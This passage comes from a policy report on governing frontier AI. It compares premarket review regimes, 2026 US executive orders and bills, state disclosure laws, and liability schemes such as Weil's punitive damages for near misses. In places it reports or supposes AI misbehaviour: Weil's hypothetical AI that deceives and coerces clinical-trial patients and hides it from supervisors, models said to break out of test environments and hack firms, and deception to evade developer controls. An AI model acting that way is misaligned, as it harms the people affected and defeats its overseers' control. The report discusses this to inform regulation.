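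| AI device through 510(k) | FDA | As safe and effective as an older device | It stays off the market |
| Listed high-risk use in the EU, from December 2027 | Usually the provider | The Act's requirements on data, risk and oversight | Sale goes ahead |
| Medical device with more than minimal risk in the EU | Notified body | Device law, with the AI Act's rules from August 2028 | It stays off the market |
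| Powerful general-purpose model in the EU | The developer, with possible later checks by the Commission | Duty to assess and reduce serious risks | Release goes ahead |
| Public chatbot in China | The provider, then the internet regulator | Mostly limits on content | It stays off the market |

The FDA's full premarket approval comes closest to drug approval, but very few AI devices go through it. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA can also keep a device off the market, but it demands much less evidence. This route works tolerably well for a program that reads one kind of scan, because a reviewer can compare the program's answers with known diagnoses.

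China's system is the closest of the three to drug approval for a general-purpose product, because the regulator examines each service and can block its release. It shows that a government can hold this veto and still let hundreds of services reach the market. But the Chinese review is narrower than the FDA's. A provider does not have to prove that its chatbot is useful, and officials can judge in an afternoon whether its answers are objectionable, without waiting to see how they affect users.

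The EU comes closer to checking powerful models for the right things, because it requires their developers to look for serious dangers as well as forbidden content. However, developers don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve their tests before releasing a model. If the Office later found the tests inadequate, it could order the model off the market, but people might have been using it for months by then.

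## American proposals to review frontier AI models before release

In early December 2026, no American law required the government to review a frontier model before its developer released it. Politicians had been proposing such a review for more than three years. Their proposals differ mainly in what the government could do if it objected to a model. The strongest would require a developer to get a license or approval before releasing a model. Others would allow release unless the government blocked it. Some would give officials time to test the model but no power to stop its release. The weakest would only require developers to publish information.

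### Licensing ideas from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a similar system. An independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, provided they test the models before release, manage the risks and report incidents. The framework was closer to licensing a firm than to approving each product, and it set no deadline for a decision.

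Altman later turned against government approval, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring it before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a more detailed bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which might include licensing.

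### "Just like an FDA drug"

The White House began considering review before release because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic described it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order for models like this. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying they would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

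Taken literally, that would have been premarket approval, with the burden of proof on the developer, but the government had no agency ready to run it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, CAISI had about 30 staff and had completed 40 evaluations. The FDA has about 18,000 staff.

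Hassett's colleagues soon distanced themselves from his remark. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played it down inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). David Sacks, a venture investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser until March, argued on television that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He thought the United States should strengthen its own computer systems instead of restraining its companies.

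The draft order that leaked in May was already much less strict than drug approval. It would have let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

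The White House invited technology executives to a signing on May 21. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, each spoke to Trump in the hours before the event, and he canceled it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to Newsday, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, without a ceremony. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks. The order works as follows:

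1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

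The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* places them before the public release, but the order sets no waiting period for that step.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order but does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Another clause provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA's decision that its model was covered, nor could a member of the public use it to sue if they thought officials had overlooked a danger.

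Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", and that the order did not explain how the government would deal with a threat it found. The second objection is hard to answer because the order would give the NSA no way to prevent a release, even if the agency concluded on day 29 that the model was too dangerous to share.

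The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, doubted that the order would change much. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order mostly as an extension of that practice to more agencies.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

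On September 29 Trump signed another executive order and an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord contained safety promises but no dates. On December 3 the companies reached an agreement with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Each company agreed to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same, by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and reviews by company boards.

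On paper, a developer can still release a model whenever it likes, but some observers think the administration already licenses models in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls its system "de facto" licensing and notes that in mid-October the framework for reviewing models was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The newsletter writers Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, likewise say that a licensing bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

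A company may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shows that officials have other ways to pressure a developer. If review has become a condition of release, officials hold something like a veto over new models. An unpublished framework gives developers none of the deadlines, hearings and appeals that drug companies have. It also gives the public no assurance that officials would block a dangerous model made by a company they favored.

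### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. The table compares the main types of proposal, using one or two examples of each.

| Proposal | If the government does nothing | Who must show what | Wait before release | What a developer can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (MONITOR Act) | The model stays unreleased | Developer: that the model should be approved | Until approval | Sue the agency, as with most federal decisions |
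| Standards and a power to block (SAFE AI Act) | Release goes ahead if the model has met the standards | Developer: that it meets them; government: that it is still too dangerous | As long as testing takes | Sue the agency |
| Power to block (Senate talks) | Release goes ahead | Developer, if asked: that it took reasonable precautions; government: that the model is unsafe | No fixed wait | Challenge the decision in federal court |
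| Power to block through a court (Anthropic's draft) | Release goes ahead | Government: that a catastrophe is imminent | No fixed wait | Contest the case before a judge rules |
| Compulsory access (Warner's bill) | Release goes ahead after the access period | Nobody | 45 days | Little to appeal, since the release goes ahead |
| Voluntary access (June order) | Release goes ahead | Nobody | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Decline to take part |
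| Disclosure (state laws) | Release goes ahead | State: that the developer broke its duties | None | Defend itself in court |

Testing may leave real doubt about whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under an approval rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, the model could not be released until that doubt was resolved. Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on whether the standards required the developer to rule the danger out and, if they didn't, on the commerce secretary's judgment. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose, because doubt does not show that a catastrophe is imminent. In California, the developer could publish its assessment and release the model the same day. Current tests can rarely prove that a model is safe, so such cases may be common, and the burden of proof would then decide most of them.

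### The Senate's attempts

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to give the government access to a model for 45 days before its release, compared with the 30 days allowed by the June order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill.

Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters account of its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. A later Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing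 catastrophe* (2026), adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

This would have been close to the 1938 drug law, under which sale could begin unless the agency objected in time.

The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

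### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

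The government could block a model only by showing a court a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Politico noted that this language resembles California's. The numbers match, but the word "imminent" narrows the definition considerably. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk but requires only that it be "foreseeable and material". A model that could help someone build a weapon next year poses a material risk, but a judge might well decide that the risk is not imminent.

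Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would prevent the crudest kind of bias, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. The expert panels that food companies pay to judge their ingredients have the same problem.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. He may be right if the administration can currently stop a release by informal pressure, because a statute with a high threshold would give companies a firm reason to resist. But the draft would give the government more authority than the June order alone, which contains no power to block anything.

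### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the FRONTIER Act on June 4. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The pair introduced a shorter version as a bill in July. It covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later modifications, and put heavier duties on the developers that spent the most.

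Under that version, a developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", meaning that it mainly lets the government see what developers are doing, though it also included an emergency power. Obernolte and his allies argued that basing the duties on spending would spare small companies red tape.

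Trahan revised the bill in November. The new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have independent organizations evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. It would not set binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear how a developer could know in advance what would get its model blocked. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

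A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

### SAFE and MONITOR

Beyer, along with Democrat Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a full discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that still seemed unacceptably dangerous.

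The bill would cover developers' internal use of models, which a rule on sales alone would miss. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require people to keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Drug law has no close equivalent, since the FDA does not limit how quickly a company may invent drugs.

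The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Several generations of models could appear in that time. On the other hand, with 30 people, CAISI could hardly place evaluators in every large developer. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, has called the center "chronically underfunded" and wants Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. The center had received a total of $30 million since 2024.

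Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It comes closest to drug approval because developers would need permission to release an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the models, so the government would rely on private reviewers, much as the EU does for medical devices.

Neither house had passed any of these bills by early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire. The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

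### State laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, and none requires approval. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, describes their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, and generally has 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. This gives companies some incentive to keep their commitments, but it may also lead them to commit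 to less.

New York came closer to restricting releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would not have required developers to get official permission before a release, and the governor negotiated the removal of the ban before signing the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, sets out the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and checks what they tell it. That evidence can later guide stricter rules. This approach suits a field in which nobody yet knows which tests a regulator should demand. But some of the evidence may arrive too late. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally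 require a company to report an incident only if it has caused actual death, injury or loss, although a model's deception to evade its developer's controls can also count.

### Should federal law override the states?

The Obernolte and Trahan draft of June would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

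Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of fifty state standards, which Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the FRONTIER Act, saw as a patchwork. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum just as the technology was changing fastest.

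The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for most products. California's law served as a model for the other two, so a developer that complies with one has already done much of what the others require. The argument would be stronger if a state required approval, because a single refusal in California could delay a model across the country.

Politicians have moved toward Carson's position. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption to three functions, and none of the three main current bills would override stronger state laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, though the company has since conceded that its wording was not precise enough.

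### China and the fear of a permanent bureaucracy

Trump objected that review could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Sacks estimated that rival models would catch up in hacking ability within six months. If so, a 90-day review would have used up half of that lead, and the 30 days in the final order about a sixth. A delay of a few weeks matters less if the government and its partners use it to fix the weaknesses the model finds, which is the kind of preparation Sacks recommended, and more if reviews run late, as the FDA's did for decades.

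Sacks also worried that a voluntary review might become mandatory, even though the May draft had ruled that out. The order Trump signed in June reflects a similar general suspicion of bureaucracy, and attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

The history of food and drug law gives some support to the fear that AI review will turn into an approval requirement. Congress replaced waiting periods with approval requirements for both drugs and medical devices, though it did the reverse for food packaging. The drug law changed after a near disaster, so whether the same happens to AI review may depend more on accidents than on the wording of the first order.

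### Distrust of companies and of secret testing

Supporters of compulsory review mostly argue that developers cannot be left to judge themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She added that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms. Maloy said more mildly that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Senator Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

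Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made similar demands in a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. They called for government standards and mandatory independent audits, and complained that companies had not been open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. Their complaint is a strong argument against voluntary disclosure, but it does not by itself establish that the government must approve every model, because a duty to report with heavy penalties might also reveal such cases.

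Görgen criticizes the government's role. The FDA is a civilian agency that invites public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and must defend its decisions in court. The NSA's tests are classified, and it answers mainly to congressional intelligence committees. He argues that a model the NSA has examined in secret has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus, which is different from passing a safety review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can check.

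Some secrecy is unavoidable. A published account of how a model broke into a network could help others repeat the attack, and the FDA also keeps companies' trade secrets confidential. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to see advanced models early. But the NSA could have early access without deciding whether a model passes review. Because it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, it may prefer to keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use. A civilian regulator could receive the NSA's findings, publish the standard a model has to meet and announce whether it passed, while keeping the dangerous details classified.

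## Proposals to govern AI through liability

Lawsuits would avoid some disputes over government review, such as which agency should test a frontier model and what score the model needs to pass. Developers would release models when they liked and pay for any harm the models caused. Supporters argue that developers understand their models better than any agency does, and that the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to act on what they know. Courts don't need a test agreed in advance, because they examine failures that have already happened. A developer that expects to pay for every kind of harm also has to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

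Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued against the EU's AI Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, while lawmakers were still negotiating it. They wanted to control AI mainly through liability, divided between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has worked out the idea in the most detail. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence law is too lenient on developers. A victim has to prove that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. But nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a developer can follow every established practice and still release a dangerous model. Courts also rarely consider whether an activity was worth its risks. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not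 whether he needed such a large car.

Weil would treat the development of frontier models like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law imposes strict liability. Developers would then have a reason to invent new precautions, and to hold a model back if existing ones were inadequate. However, the rule for dangerous activities covers only foreseeable harms.

### Damages for a near miss

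Strict liability does not help if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

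In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (Cp ÷ Ct) × (Ep ÷ Ea)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the model.
- Cp is the plaintiff's own loss, and Ct is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
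- Ep measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the risk of disaster, and Ea is the average for all the compensable injuries.

If precautions that halve an injury also halve the risk of disaster, Ep is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, Ep is 0.2. Suppose the AI's deception injured 50 of the patients, with an Ep of 1, and a simple dosing error injured the other 50, with an Ep of 0.2. The average Ep is 0.6, so the deceived patients receive about $33 million each and the others about $6.7 million each.

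The clinical trial example treats the failed trial as certain. If the chance of failure were only 10%, Ct would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the punitive damages would rise to $20 billion. The developer would still pay $2 billion on average, but an award that large might bankrupt it.

Weil's plan to award punitive damages for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose a developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages can account for disasters costing up to $10 trillion. If there are ten, the limit is $100 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $6 trillion at $6 million per death, which is within the first limit but far above the second. Weil accepts that governments may need FDA-style approval as a backstop if near misses turn out to be rare.

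Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a disaster less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says this is why the formula must give so much weight to the link between the injury and the larger risk. The strength of that link may be the hardest part of the formula for a jury to estimate.

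Weil suggests estimating N by testing whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and how likely it would be to do so. Courts would then need much the same tests as a regulator. He replies that a regulator has to guess at the same risk before anyone has seen how the model fails. This is fair, but it weakens the claim that liability can do without agreed tests.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, though a legislature could change that requirement. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but a state could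 not override these constitutional limits by statute.

### Who caused the harm?

Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that courts may treat the criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation back to the developer. The hospital could still sue the criminal, but the criminal probably has little money.

When an AI agent causes harm, liability can be hard to divide among the parties involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that follows a misleading page on a vendor's website and places a harmful order forty times before anyone notices. The vendor, the maker of the search tool, the model's developer and the business that let the agent spend money all contributed. Without a record of what the agent read, decided and did, a court cannot divide the loss among them. A duty to keep such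 records would be a modest rule that applies before harm, and lawsuits over agents would depend on it.

Lawsuits cannot address some harms. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over election disinformation. He also gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights, helping rivals catch up and pressuring another developer into a careless release. A court would not hold the first company responsible for harm caused by the second company's model.

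### What insurers did

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes liability as working in practice through insurance, because insurers pay many of the claims and can demand precautions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from policies. One exclusion Berkley proposed applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

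In 2025 other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began working through a startup called Armilla to cover losses from AI tools that performed worse than expected. But the sums available to the largest developers were small. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person disputed even that figure. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a single flaw.

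Weil's plan would make developers buy insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. It would come close to premarket approval, with the insurer deciding instead of an agency. If their exclusions are a guide, insurers might refuse to cover many models, or cover so little that the public would still bear the largest risks.

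### Testing combined with liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modeled how testing, approval and liability affect a developer's choices. The developer first decides how novel an algorithm to build. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their harm to the public is harder to predict. The developer can then release the algorithm to everyone or try it on a small group to learn how much harm it does.

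Suppose an algorithm would earn $300 million, which in the model is also its full value to users. It has a 10% chance of doing $5 billion of harm and otherwise does none. The expected harm of $500 million exceeds that value, so nobody should release it untested.

| Rule | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| No regulation | Releases it at once, because other people bear nearly all the harm |
| Unlimited liability | Expects to pay $500 million, so it tests first and sells only if the algorithm is harmless |
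| Liability limited to its revenue | Expects to pay only $30 million, so it releases at once |
| Compulsory test and limited liability | Tests first, and gives up if the test reveals the harm, because damages would take all its revenue |

A compulsory test is not enough by itself, because a developer that is not liable for harm can ignore a bad result and release the algorithm anyway. Requiring approval as well would prevent that release. But even an approved algorithm may do some harm, and a developer that does not pay for that harm will build riskier algorithms than it should. Combining testing with liability corrects both problems, even if the company can lose no more than its revenue. The main drawback is that testing needlessly delays algorithms that are clearly safe enough to release at once. Guerreiro and colleagues think this delay would be small, since a test takes up little of a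 product's useful life.

In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) favor approval. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 1%, it expects to pay only $50 million even under unlimited liability, so it releases the algorithm at once. The regulator could correct this with a tax only if it knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less. With a compulsory test followed by the regulator's decision, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

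The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The later one treats the algorithm as fixed, so it leaves out the choice of what to build, which is where approval fell short in the earlier version. Together they suggest using liability to influence what developers build and approval to restrain developers who are overconfident. But the later version judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, approval enforces that mistake. Both versions also assume that a small trial reveals useful information about the harm and that the developer can withdraw the product, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

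Using another economic model, Chen et al. similarly find that damages above the actual harm can improve welfare for ordinary accidents, but that regulation can do better against extreme risks.

### The first chatbot lawsuits

The best-known American cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Claims against Google, which had links to the company, were also allowed to proceed.

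In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement may have compensated the families, but it left no verdict on whether the design was defective and no appeals court ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. In November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The parents respond that a safe design should anticipate a distressed teenager getting around the safeguards.

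In December 2025, Bexis (2025) noted on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers that no court had yet decided liability in a chatbot case. Developers deciding how much to spend on safety therefore still mostly had to guess what the law would require, which can lead them to take too much care or too little.

### Two European directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove a defect and the harm it caused. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be right.

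The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It leaves out purely financial loss and discrimination. In most countries a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense weakens the claim that liability covers risks nobody foresaw.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence under national law by letting courts presume that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a biased program must therefore still rely on national law to prove that the company's breach caused the rejection.

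### American liability bills

| Proposal | Who could sue | Whom | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | The state attorney general | Developers of the most expensive models | Failure to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe |
| AI LEAD Act, Senate, 2025 | Injured people and attorneys general | Developers, and deployers that alter or misuse a system | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
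| Hawley-Murphy bill, Senate, 2026 | Presumably the victims of hacking, as well as prosecutors | Developers and users of AI agents | Reckless design or deployment |
| CLAIM Act, House draft, 2026 | Third parties harmed by an agent | Developers | Strict liability |

California's SB 1047 combined liability with duties before release, such as writing a safety plan. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic at first wanted the state to penalize companies only after a catastrophe, and only if their safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough and that after the worst catastrophes there may be nobody left to sue. Legislators narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled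 out large models regardless of how people used them.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products nationwide (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A business that only deployed a system could get a case against it dismissed if the developer was available to sue and able to pay (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). This rule gives the developer the incentive to prevent harm, but lets victims seek money from the deployer when the developer can't be sued or can't pay. The trial lawyers' association supports the bill, while Bexis criticizes it for relying on congressional findings of harm that no court had confirmed.

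Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the agent hacking incidents of 2026 with a narrower bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make developers and operators liable in both civil and criminal cases. Hawley described the standard as recklessness, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead says developers would have to put "reasonable limits" on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters because a company can be careless without being reckless. At a September hearing, Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly stressed competition with China instead.

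Trahan's CLAIM Act draft, released on October 7, goes furthest of the four. It would hold developers strictly liable for harm their agents do. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft aims to make it easier for third parties to sue. The case for strict liability is stronger for someone whose computer an agent attacks than for a customer who accepted some risk, because the third party never chose to use the product.

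The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model law closer to Weil's. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect. Developers could not use as a defense that the AI model had acted on its own. The group's other model bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers (Future of Life Institute).

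### The Trump administration's position

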